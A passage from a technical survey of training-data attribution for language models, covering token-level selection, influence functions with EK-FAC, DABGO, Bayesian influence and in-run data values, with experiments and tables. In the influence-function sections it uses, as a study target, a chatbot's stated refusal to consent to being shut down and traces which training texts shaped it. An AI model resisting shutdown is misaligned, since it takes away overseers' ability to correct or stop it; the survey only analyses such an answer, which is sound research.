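| Standard fine-tuning | 42.5 | 52.0 | 68.9 |
| ssToken | 43.2 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| AlphaToken, fine-tuning | 44.7 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.7 | 32.3 | 46.5 |
| ConfPO | 27.8 | 35.5 | 47.7 |
| AlphaToken, preference optimization | 29.5 | 37.0 | 49.5 |

AlphaToken beat the best rival by 1.5 to 2.8 points. On Gemma, standard fine-tuning raised coding accuracy from 35.4% to 58.8% but reduced general accuracy from 51.2% to 45.2%. With AlphaToken, coding accuracy rose to 62.2% and general accuracy fell only to 50.3%. The results are averages over three runs that differed little, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3.4-point coding lead over standard fine-tuning amounts to five or six problems.

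The margins were smaller in two additional comparisons on Gemma. On the coding task, AlphaToken beat TALR, a method designed to reduce forgetting, by 0.95 points. When Liu, Wu and Du fine-tuned on mathematics instead, AlphaToken beat the next-best method, LESS, by 1.2 points. LESS selects whole samples, and it did better there than every token-selection method except AlphaToken.

The best evidence for the ranking comes from training Gemma on different halves of the tokens. The top half gave an overall score 7.4 points higher than a random half and 13.6 points higher than the bottom half. These differences imply a score of about 42.6 for the bottom half, slightly below the model's 43.3 before fine-tuning, and about 48.8 for the random half, which is worse than training on all tokens. The token scores clearly contain information about which tokens help. But there is no comparison with the same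 token scores added up by sample, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing among tokens within a response.

### Ablations and cost

Removing parts of the score from the Gemma fine-tuning experiment had uneven effects:

| Parts of the score | General ability | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 50.3 | 62.2 | 56.2 |
| Target terms only | 46.6 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Retention terms only | 52.2 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
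| Direct terms only | 50.4 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| Causal terms only | 49.5 | 56.3 | 52.9 |

Dropping the retention terms hardly changes the overall score. It mainly improves coding and weakens general ability, so the proxy is useful to a developer who cares about that balance but doesn't make the model better on average. Using the retention terms alone gives a surprisingly good overall score, higher than ssToken's, even though they contain no information from the coding validation set.

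Adding the causal terms to the direct ones gains 1.5 points, even though a loss mask doesn't remove the later effects that the causal terms are meant to measure. This may be because counting those effects twice gives useful extra weight to tokens that many later predictions depend on. The ablation can't distinguish this from Liu, Wu and Du's explanation that causal terms supply long-range credit.

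The results of the preference experiments are less consistent. Gemma's overall score was 36.1 with direct terms alone, 35.6 with causal terms added for the next four positions, and 37.0 with a window of 32. The average win rate also varied irregularly with λ. It fell from 31.1% at 0.6 to 28.1% at 1.2, rose to 29.6% at the default of 1.5, and fell to 25.9% at 1.8. Some of these differences are probably noise, and the overall scores at 0.6 and 1.5 differ by only about 0.1 points.

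One epoch of fine-tuning Llama with AlphaToken took 7.3 hours, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 hours for the other token-selection methods. Peak memory during scoring was 28.6 gigabytes, compared with 18.7 to 24.4 for the other methods. In preference optimization, an epoch took 7.7 hours, 38% longer than with ConfPO. These times exclude computing the Fisher matrix, and Liu, Wu and Du do not report how long training takes without token selection. AlphaToken saves no computation by training on half of the tokens, because it must process all of them to choose which half to keep.

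## Influence functions after training, for documents and tokens

Influence functions estimate how the target loss would change if one sample counted slightly more or less in training. They need only the trained model and its training data, so the target doesn't have to be chosen before training starts, as it does for in-run values. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

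### From a small change in weight to a score

Let w* be the weights that minimise the average loss over N training samples. Now add the loss of one sample z a second time, multiplied by a small number ε:

w(ε) = the minimiser of (1/N) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ) + ε ℓ(w; z)

Setting ε to −1/N removes z from the training set. The gradient is zero at every minimum, so

(1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(w(ε); zᵢ) + ε ∇ℓ(w(ε); z) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

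H (dw/dε) + g(z) = 0

Here H is the Hessian of the average training loss, not of the validation loss as in earlier sections, and g(z) is the gradient of z at w*. The minimum therefore moves at the rate −H⁻¹g(z). Taking the dot product with the target gradient g* gives the rate at which the target loss changes, and removal corresponds to a change of −1/N in ε. The predicted rise in the target loss without z, which is the credit z gets, is

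I(z) = (1/N) g*·H⁻¹g(z)

Apart from the constant, this score differs from a gradient dot product only in the factor H⁻¹, which divides a gradient's component along each eigenvector of H by the curvature in that direction. Agreement between gradients counts for more where the training loss is nearly flat, because a small gradient from one sample moves the minimum a long way there. Because H is symmetric, one can compute v = H⁻¹g* once per target and then take the dot product of v with each training gradient.

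In the one-weight model with training numbers 2, 4 and 9 and validation number 6, this formula gives the 9 a credit of 1.33, whereas retraining without it gives 4.0. The gap comes from two linear approximations. First, the formula predicts that w falls from 5 to 3.67, but it falls to 3 because removing the 9 also removes a third of the curvature. Second, the slope of the target loss at w = 5 implies that the fall to 3 raises the loss by 2.0, but the actual rise is 4.0. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With 1,000 training numbers, the predicted shift would be 0.1% too small.

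### Curvature in a large network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H has directions of zero curvature and no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss stops falling, so H may have directions of negative curvature. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that these two problems cause most of the error of influence functions in neural networks.

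Bae and colleagues responded by redefining what the score estimates. Starting from the final weights wₛ, whether or not they are a minimum, they consider the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(outputs at w, outputs at wₛ) + ε ℓ(w; z) + (λ/2) ‖w − wₛ‖²

where D measures how much the model's predictions on a training sample have changed. The objective adjusts the model to fit z a little better or worse while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. Differentiating as before gives

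I(z) = (1/N) g*·(G + λI)⁻¹g(z)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. It never has negative curvature, and adding the damping term λ makes it invertible. The score describes a small adjustment to the finished model, not a new training run. Grosse and colleagues caution that the score can't capture how a sample helps form a new mechanism that requires several layers to change together.

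G is still far too large to write out. A single 768 × 3,072 matrix in GPT-2 Small has 2.4 million weights, so its block of G alone has about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC (Martens and Grosse, 2015) ignores interactions between layers and, within a layer, treats the input a as statistically independent of the error signal b. The block then factors into two small matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and S (the average of bbᵀ), which for this layer have about 10 million entries in total. Without damping, applying the inverse to the target gradient, arranged as a matrix V, takes only two matrix multiplications, S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

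EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues use, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. The eigenvectors of A and S define a rotated set of coordinates. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each coordinate as the product of one eigenvalue from A and one from S, whereas EK-FAC uses the mean squared gradient along that coordinate. To apply the inverse, a program rotates the target gradient into these coordinates, divides each entry by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.

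Text complicates the measurement because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its positions. The mean square of that sum grows in proportion to T if its T terms are unrelated, and to T² if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues therefore fit A and S as if positions were independent, but measure the curvatures with the gradients of whole sequences. They apply the method only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, and treat the attention layers as fixed. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, EK-FAC must store more than five times as many numbers as the layer has weights. To save memory on their 52-billion-parameter model, they split each factor into two blocks.

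To check the approximation, they optimised the modified objective directly for small networks and approximately for a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC's scores correlated with the results about as well as those from LiSSA, an older method that may take thousands of iterations per target, and clearly better than gradient dot products. For one target, a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down, EK-FAC scored a talk about Spartan warriors highest among 100,000 sequences. The talk and the refusal share the phrase "as long as possible". The gradient dot product gave its highest score to instructions for a craft project. The check supports EK-FAC as an approximation to the modified objective but doesn't test how well that objective predicts retraining.

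### Searching the training data

Once EK-FAC is fitted, computing v for a new target takes little compute. Most of the compute goes into calculating g(z) for every candidate. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive program would repeat it for each target. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work.

The first, TF-IDF filtering, ranks training sequences by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and computes gradients only for the top 10,000. It misses texts that influenced the model through their meaning but use different words from the query. If two queries have different influential texts, it is also unclear whether the difference comes from influence or from the filter.

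Query batching instead computes each training gradient once and compares it with many targets. Keeping all the vectors v in memory is difficult because each is as large as the layers it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximate each layer's part of v with a rank-32 matrix. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, this requires storing about 123,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million. They found the error negligible, and hundreds of queries then fit in memory. They estimated that, for most queries, 5 million unfiltered sequences contain as many highly influential ones as the filter finds. They scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens.

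*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about query batching. It compared query batching with two methods that store a compressed gradient for each training sentence. Those two methods ranked sentences almost identically, but their rank correlations with query batching were only 0.20 to 0.75. Sentences with the target property were still nearly as common in query batching's top ten as in theirs. The comparison used only 16 pairs of queries per property, and because all three methods compress something, it doesn't establish which ranking is best.

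The scans showed that influence is concentrated, though not in just a handful of texts. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would make the answer about 10% more likely. A sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, but a score for the whole sequence doesn't identify those phrases.

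### Influence at each position

Grosse and colleagues mainly score tokens with the position score from the previous section, replacing the validation gradient with v. Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the scores of all layers and positions add up to the sequence's approximate influence. They used these scores to make heatmaps of 512-token sequences for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

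The heatmaps are easy to misread. The position with a high score usually precedes the word whose prediction mattered, as with "of" in the sentence about water. A token's score can also reflect information from other tokens, because the input aₜ depends on earlier tokens and the error signal bₜ depends on later ones. If attention collects the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may score highly, even though removing it would matter less than removing a word. Grosse and colleagues could also learn little from the sign of a single token's score. They recommend the heatmaps for finding the influential part of a sequence, such as a sentence or a phrase.

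They also noticed that sequences whose influence came from very few positions often seemed irrelevant to the query. With s as the list of position scores, they mark a sequence as spurious if

‖s‖₂ / ‖s‖₁ > 2/3

The ratio divides the square root of the sum of the squared scores by the sum of their absolute values. If k positions have equal scores and the rest have scores of zero, the ratio is 1/√k. That is 1 for one position, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three, so only extremely concentrated patterns exceed the limit. Unless Grosse and colleagues state otherwise, the examples in their paper are the highest-scoring sequences that pass this test. They leave open whether the rejected sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

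### Erasing a token as label or as input

Their alternative, which erases a token either as a label or as an input, also works with v in place of g*. The label score is then v·∇ℓₜ, which is the loss-term score with a curvature correction. Moving the weights a little in the direction −v makes the target answer more likely, so a training token scores high if the same move makes that token easier to predict. Label scores add up to the sequence's influence, but input scores generally don't.

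For the shutdown refusal, one of the most influential texts for the 52-billion-parameter model was a story about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake in the desert. The position heatmap highlighted words such as "he" and "well". Label erasure highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink", which are easier to connect with a wish to survive. But readers may prefer a heatmap because it fits the explanation they expect. Retraining with the loss on the highlighted words masked would be a better test.

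### Larger steps towards and away from the answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also move the model and observe the loss on training text, but with larger steps in both directions. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. One copy takes ten gradient steps that make the generated answer more likely, which leads to weights w₋, and the other takes ten steps that make it less likely, which leads to w₊. Each step divides the gradient by a diagonal estimate of the Fisher information, so that weights important for other text move less. The score of a training sample is

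|ℓ(z; w₋) − ℓ(z; w₊)|

For small steps, this is proportional to the absolute value of an influence function with a diagonal curvature matrix. For larger steps, it can also reflect how the gradients change over the step.

Berdoz and colleagues describe the method as suitable for any granularity, but their formula gives one score per sequence, and their experiments rank sequences of 256 tokens. The same two forward passes would also give a loss gap for each token, which would be a label score. But taking the absolute value of each token's gap, as the formula does for sequences, would hide whether the token helped or hurt. If two tokens have gaps of 0.3 and −0.2, their combined gap is 0.1, but their absolute gaps add up to 0.5, so the token scores must keep their signs to add up to the combined gap.

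DABGO needs no training gradients, only two forward passes over the candidates. But each new answer needs its own pair of models, and so another two passes. Scoring 100 answers takes 200 forward passes over the data. Query batching takes the equivalent of about three, not counting the dot products, assuming a forward and backward pass together take about three times the computation of a forward pass alone.

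In their main test, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one step on the k highest-scoring sequences and measured the average relative change in the answer's probability. For a small GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the change with k = 20 was 77% for DABGO, 68% for the keyword ranking BM25, 10% for the gradient-based method TrackStar and 9% for random sequences. With k = 1, BM25 scored higher than DABGO (159% versus 134%). For a model trained on novels, DABGO reached 471% with k = 20, and the next best method, a search by text embeddings, reached 258%.

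This test somewhat favours DABGO. To first order, how a step on the training text affects the answer depends on the same dot product as how a step on the answer affects the training text. The test also counts changes in either direction, so a text that makes the answer less likely can count as a success. Retraining is a stronger check. When Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 sequences from the novels and retrained, the loss on the answer was higher with DABGO's choices removed than with those of the other three methods, but the experiment covered only four answers.

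### Covariances of token losses

One can also avoid gradients of individual samples by moving the weights at random. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider a probability distribution over weights near the final model:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

Weights with a low training loss are more probable, and γ keeps them close to w*. If z is counted slightly more, the average target loss falls at a rate equal to the covariance between the loss on z and the target loss, which is a standard result from statistical physics. So z is helpful if random changes to the weights that make it easier to predict also tend to make the target easier to predict. Kreer and colleagues define influence as the negative of this covariance, so the sign here is the reverse of theirs.

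The covariance can be calculated exactly for the one-weight model. Without the γ term, w has a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1/3. The covariance between the losses on the 9 and on the validation number is then 1.39, while the influence function gives 1.33. The extra 0.06 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the first-order formula leaves out. For networks where the classical formula is valid, Kreer and colleagues show that it is the leading term of the covariance.

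A token's score is the covariance between its loss and the target loss, which can also be the loss on a single token. Because covariance is linear, the scores of all tokens in a sample add up exactly to the sample's score. These are label scores, since each loss term belongs to the token that the model predicts. Kreer and colleagues' heatmaps show correlations instead, which keep tokens with very variable losses from dominating but don't add up to the sample's score.

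To estimate the covariances, Kreer and colleagues take noisy gradient steps around the final model and record the loss of every candidate and query token after each step. With three thousand candidate tokens and three thousand query tokens, the same runs would yield nine million pairwise scores. Kreer and colleagues argue that classical methods would need a separate pass for every token. This is true for query tokens, because each has its own gradient, but not for training tokens, because Grosse and colleagues' erasure method scores all the tokens of a training sequence together.

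However, every draw requires a forward pass over all the candidates. The speed test used 2,000 draws, which take as much computation as about 670 passes of ordinary training over the same text. This is practical for a few hundred sequences but not for a corpus. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for the largest Pythia models, mainly because EK-FAC had to fit its curvature matrices first. EK-FAC is more efficient when there are many queries, because it fits those matrices only once.

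Kreer and colleagues tested accuracy by retraining image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and checking how well the scores predicted the resulting losses. Their method was about as accurate as EK-FAC and slightly better on smaller datasets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster for these small networks. When they fine-tuned the small language model Pythia-14M, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weights for language models, where good settings for γ and the noise are not yet known.

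The evidence for single tokens consists of examples from Pythia-2.8B, where "She" correlated highly with "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". These pairs make sense, but similarity in meaning doesn't show that training on one token changed the prediction of the other.

### Exact sums by position in larger models

The dattri-LLM library computes a score for each position in a sequence using plain gradient dot products, K-FAC or EK-FAC. With all three methods, the position scores add up exactly to the sequence's score, which is only an estimate of the effect of training. Liu and colleagues don't claim that every attribution method's scores can be split this way.

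In one example, Pythia-410M had to complete "Wilmington", the name of the town where Michael Jordan went to high school, and a training paragraph contained this fact. The plain dot product spread credit over the whole paragraph and ranked "in" first and "Wil" second. With K-FAC or EK-FAC, "Wil" came first, followed by "in" and the rest of the name, and the text after the school's name got almost no credit. As with the shrimp example, correcting for curvature made the scores more concentrated and easier to interpret.

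Scoring individual tokens limits how much a developer can compress the stored gradient information. For large models, Liu and colleagues project each layer's inputs and error signals to 64 numbers each per position. The layer's gradient for a whole sequence, summed over positions, is then a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries. Keeping the positions of a 512-token sequence separate takes 65,536 numbers, 16 times as many. A developer who stores only the summed matrices can score the sequence for a new query but cannot divide the score among its tokens.

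With this compression and four H200 GPUs, the library's EK-FAC scored 84 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter one. At these rates, scanning 10 million sequences would take about 33 hours for the smaller model and three weeks for the larger one. On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

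To measure the accuracy of influence scores, Liu and colleagues continued training three language models for 16 steps on 512 sequences. They repeated the run 50 times, each time without one sequence, and compared the changes in loss on 64 held-out texts with the scores. Besides EK-FAC, they tested AdamW-influence, which tracks a sequence's effect through the later steps of the run.

| Rank correlation with leave-one-out results | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
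|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer and mask | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

EK-FAC's scores are informative about these runs, but the correlations for the two larger models are modest. The comparison uses whole 128-token sequences. A token's share of the score could be wrong even when the sequence's total is right, because errors at different positions can cancel.

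### What makes a sentence influential

A sentence can get a high score for several reasons. For a query about Paris, it might state the relevant fact, mention Paris, or have a similar grammatical form. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by controlling the training data. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentences that had a given property, then selected the queries that only the full-corpus model got right. For these queries, they checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the removed sentences. Their models were GPT-2-style networks trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

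Each query paired a correct sentence with at least one incorrect variant. Training sentences were ranked by the difference between their influence on the correct and incorrect versions, which largely cancels out the effect of whatever the versions share.

| Property | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Share of the top ten with the property, best influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
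| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, in a mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | same | 26% |

K-FAC was best for all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and gradient similarity without a curvature correction was the weakest. For reflexive pronouns, a BM25 keyword search had a perfect score, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word that is easy to look up. Without the incorrect sentence for comparison, the influence rankings for reflexives and for words that need a negation became much less useful. Someone who wants to explain a model's answer often has no incorrect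 counterpart to compare it with.

Many of the other top sentences had part of the property. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. The test counted a sentence as correct only if it mentioned both, and 19% did. But Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences with only one of the names when that name was fairly rare, so retraining can't show which kind of sentence taught the model the fact.

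About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which divides each gradient by its norm to keep a few large gradients from dominating. One name then accounts for most of the score in a very short text, while in a long sentence many other tokens contribute too.

The grammar experiment removed only sentences that matched a filter, so it doesn't show whether the partial matches affected the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. For 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that their filters had not matched. This reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences did, which suggests that at least some partial matches do affect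 the model.

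## How in-run values differ from post-hoc influence

In-run values credit a document for its effect at the training steps that used it, taking all other steps as they happened. Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if the document were given slightly more or less weight in training. The two methods can credit the same document very differently, and neither estimates what would have happened if one step had left the document out and training had continued from there.

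### Two steps of training

The one-weight model from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. The weight w starts at 0 and the validation number is 6, so the validation loss starts at 18. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model trains on the 9 at the first step and on the 4 at the second. The first step moves w to 4.5 and lowers the validation loss to 1.13. The second moves w to 4.25 and raises the loss to 1.53. The in-run values are therefore 16.88 for the 9 and −0.41 for the 4.

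Without the 9, w would still be 0 at the start of the second step. The 4 would then raise it to 2 instead of lowering it from 4.5, and the final loss would be 8. The 9 lowered the final loss by only 6.47, because the 4 would have produced part of the reduction without it.

| Score | The 9 | The 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In-run value | 16.88 | −0.41 |
| Rise in final loss if its step leaves it out | 6.47 | −0.41 |
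| Influence function at the final weight | 4.16 | −0.22 |

The first two rows agree for the 4 because no step comes after it. The in-run values add up to 16.47, the total fall in validation loss. The effects of leaving out each number don't have to add up to that total, and in this example they don't.

Copies widen the gap. If the second step also uses a 9, the in-run values are 16.88 for the first copy and 0.84 for the second. Leaving out either copy leaves the same run, with one step on a 9, so each copy lowered the final loss by 0.84. The in-run value gives nearly all the credit to whichever copy the run used first.

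### Following an update through later steps

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as In-Run Data Shapley, estimates the effect that in-run values omit. Hara and colleagues defined the target quantity, shown in the second row of the table, in 2019.

Suppose that leaving sample z out of step s changes the weights by a small amount δ. The gradient at the next step then changes too, by about Hₖδ, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After the step, the change in the weights is (I − ηₖHₖ)δ. Repeating this for the rest of the run gives

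credit(z) ≈ ηₛ g*·Pₛ g(z)

where Pₛ is the product of the factors (I − ηₖHₖ) for all steps after s. The training gradient g(z) comes from the weights at step s, and the target gradient g* from the final weights. A first-order in-run value has no Pₛ and takes both gradients at step s.

In the example, Pₛ is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The 9 moved w by 4.5 at the first step, and 2.25 of that remained after the second. The formula gives the 9 a credit of 3.94. Its true credit is 6.47, and the difference comes from the curvature of the validation loss, which a first-order formula leaves out.

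The data value embedding of z is the vector ηₛPₛg(z), which doesn't depend on the target. Once a developer has stored the embeddings, computing values for a new target requires only one gradient at the final weights and a dot product with each embedding.

Computing Pₛ exactly would require a Hessian for every step. Wang, Song and colleagues replace each Hessian with the sum of g(z′)g(z′)ᵀ over the samples z′ in that batch. The embedding e(z) then becomes

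e(z) ≈ ηₛ g(z) − ηₛ Σ (g(z′)·g(z)) e(z′), summed over all samples z′ used after step s

A program works backwards from the last step and keeps the sum in a single matrix. The formula reduces a sample's credit when later samples have similar gradients. For example, an early text on quantum computing loses influence if many others on the subject follow, because the model would have learned the subject from them anyway. However, the squared gradient can be a crude substitute for the true curvature. At the second step of the toy run, the squared gradient is 0.25 and the curvature is 1.

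To save space, data value embedding compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the layers as independent. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes, compared with 170 for LoGra, an efficient implementation of influence functions. Computing the embeddings ran at 668 samples per second, while LoGra ran at 42 because it has to recalculate every training gradient at the final weights. But the speed for data value embedding appears to exclude the work of saving gradients during training. The method needs those saved gradients, so someone who has only the finished model can use LoGra but not data value embedding.

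Wang, Song and colleagues checked the scores on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They retrained it with one image left out at a time, either from the last pass over the data or from every pass, and kept the order of the batches the same. In both cases, the embeddings correlated strongly with the measured changes in loss, while influence functions correlated very weakly. An influence function gives an image the same score in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. However, leaving an image out of the last pass is an easy test because few training steps follow. They also trained the network with plain stochastic gradient descent, for which the formula was derived, rather than Adam.

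The closest evidence for language models is the 16-step leave-one-out test by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section. In that test, AdamW-influence, which also tracks a sequence's effect through later training steps, predicted the measured effects better than EK-FAC.

### What each score requires

| | In-run value | Data value embedding | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change considered | The step's batch without the unit | The rest of the run after one step without the unit | A slightly different weight for the unit in the finished model's loss |
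| Later steps | Stay as they happened | Adjust to the change | Play no part |
| When the target must be known | Before training | At any time | At any time |
| What must be stored | A running total for each unit and target | A compressed gradient for each use of each sample | The final weights, the training data and curvature estimates |
| What the score belongs to | One run | One run | One finished model |

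Retraining-based Shapley values describe the training algorithm rather than one trained model, because they average over many subsets of the training data and, if training is random, over many runs. The textbook influence function also describes the algorithm, because it assumes the training loss has a single minimum. But the version that Grosse and colleagues use describes the specific model it starts from.

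Storage differences matter more for tokens than for samples. All three scores are linear in the training gradient (for the embedding, if one holds the later Hessians fixed), so each can be split among a document's loss terms. With an influence function, a developer can compute this split years later for any document, because all gradients come from the final weights. The other two scores need token gradients from the step that used the document, so a developer must either save token scores during the run or keep the weights from that step. Wang, Song and colleagues compute embeddings only for whole samples.

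### Early and late training data

In-run values can show when during training a kind of data was useful. Wang and colleagues tracked second-order in-run values with respect to one mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps of GPT-2's training on the Pile. They added up the values by domain, leaving out domains with a negative total. ArXiv papers soon made up a much larger share of the value than of the data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then had a negative value, and ended with a share close to zero.

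Wang and colleagues suggest that the model first learns grammar and common knowledge from general text, and that it needs these for any target. Their explanation is plausible, but the result comes from one target text and the first 2% of a long run. A domain's share can also fall towards zero because the total grows, even if its contribution stays the same.

In-run values and data value embeddings lead to different conclusions about data seen late in training. The average in-run value shrinks as training goes on, because the loss usually falls fastest at the start. Using embeddings and dividing by the learning rate, Wang, Song and colleagues found three phases in Pythia-410M: a very short period at the start with high influence on the final model, a long stretch with low influence, and a gradual rise in influence until the end.

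The late rise comes from the factors in Pₛ. If the learning rate times the curvature along some direction is 0.001, about 37% of an update along that direction remains after 1,000 further steps, and 0.7% after 5,000. The last batches have few steps after them, so their effects survive almost intact. The first batches have the most steps after them, but their gradients are very large and the gradients of later batches soon become much smaller. Under the method's approximation, small later gradients mean low curvature, so later steps erase less of the early updates. The high influence of the earliest data may therefore depend in part on that approximation.

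An experiment that does not rely on the embeddings also supports the three phases. Wang, Song and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with a rule that fills each batch with samples whose gradients resemble the validation gradient. Applying the rule only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as applying it throughout, and they report that it reduced computation more than fivefold. Applying it only in the first phase, less than 4% of the run, achieved about half of the gain.

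Wang, Song and colleagues also give an example in which a training text was not the most influential source for itself. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and took a training text about a military video game as the target. After the second and third passes, the text itself had the highest score. After the first, a text about the history of war ranked above it, probably because the run had used the target text in the phase when samples have little influence. An influence function ranked an article on popular music second. They attribute such mistakes to a bias towards samples with large gradients.

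### Finding the source of a rewritten text

Two papers tested whether attribution scores can find a training text from a rewritten version of it. Wang and colleagues chose three texts from GPT-2's training data: a Wikipedia passage on a Malaysian band, a CNN article on Barack Obama's election and a page on the chemists Haber and Bosch. GPT-4 wrote four kinds of variant. The closest contained the original word for word as the answer to a writing task, and the most distant shared only its general subject. For the band passage, the most distant variant was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz.

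Each variant served as the target in turn. The table shows the original's average rank among about 320,000 training sequences, with BM25 keyword search for comparison.

| Variant | In-run, first order | In-run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 146 | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

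Both kinds of gradient score ranked the original in the top 0.1% even when almost no words matched. The difference between 142 and 292 is weak evidence for in-run values, because a single text can dominate an average over three and the influence function covered only GPT-2's last linear layers. The right rank in the last row is also unclear. Other training texts about violinists may influence a story about a violinist more than the band's article does, so a method that ranks the article lower isn't necessarily wrong.

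Wang and colleagues conclude that authors might deserve royalties for output that shares only a subject with their work. A royalty would have to depend on the size of a text's contribution, not just its rank. For the similar-topic variants, about 140 other texts on average scored higher than the original, and most texts in the corpus had values near zero.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with more targets. They took validation text from eight domains of the Pile and measured how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring training sequences came from the same domain, adjusted for the domain's size. First-order in-run values did better than influence functions in all eight domains, and more than twice as well in four. The influence functions had the same disadvantage as in the first test, and sharing a domain is only weak evidence that a training text affected the target.

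Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test to compare scores for stochastic gradient descent with their scores for Adam. They ranked only about 1,000 texts.

| Variant | In-run, SGD-based | In-run, Adam-based | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened or lightly edited original | 166 | 3.4 | 141 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 150 | 6.6 | 152 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 193 | 97 | 153 | 170 |
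| Similar topic | 233 | 69 | 150 | 328 |

For near-copies, the SGD-based score ranked the source around the top 17%, whereas in the original test it ranked the source first among 320,000. Using the wrong optimiser's formula can't fully explain this difference, because Wang and colleagues also applied SGD-based scores to an AdamW run.

Ding and colleagues trained DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, on 10,000 lines of Wikipedia text, or about 350,000 tokens. Their variants were single sentences, and DeepSeek-V3, which wrote them, had to avoid names and other distinctive words in the two most distant kinds. The original test used longer passages as targets and let GPT-4 keep names, which is probably why BM25 still found the heavy paraphrases.

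Differences in text length are another likely cause. Wang and colleagues cut their corpus into sequences of equal size, but lines of Wikipedia text range from short headings to long paragraphs. A raw dot product grows with the size of the training gradient, so some lines can rank highly for almost any target. The influence function's ranks fit this explanation, since they stay between 141 and 153 whether the target is a near-copy or only shares a topic. Adam's rescaling shrinks the largest gradients among the weights, which may reduce the problem. Dividing each gradient by its norm would be a simple way to test the length explanation, but neither paper includes this test for the paraphrases.

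The Adam-based scores were clearly better at finding close copies. The evidence that they reflect meaning is less convincing, because the source ranked higher for a sentence on a similar topic (69) than for one with the same meaning (97). Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, so each row may cover as few as five targets.

### Should in-run values match retraining?

Yang and colleagues, who developed Local Shapley, compared it and in-run values with retraining-based values on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. They used a graph neural network, which classifies each paper using information from its neighbours. They report that in-run values agreed less with the retraining-based values than Local Shapley did and were less useful for selecting training data.

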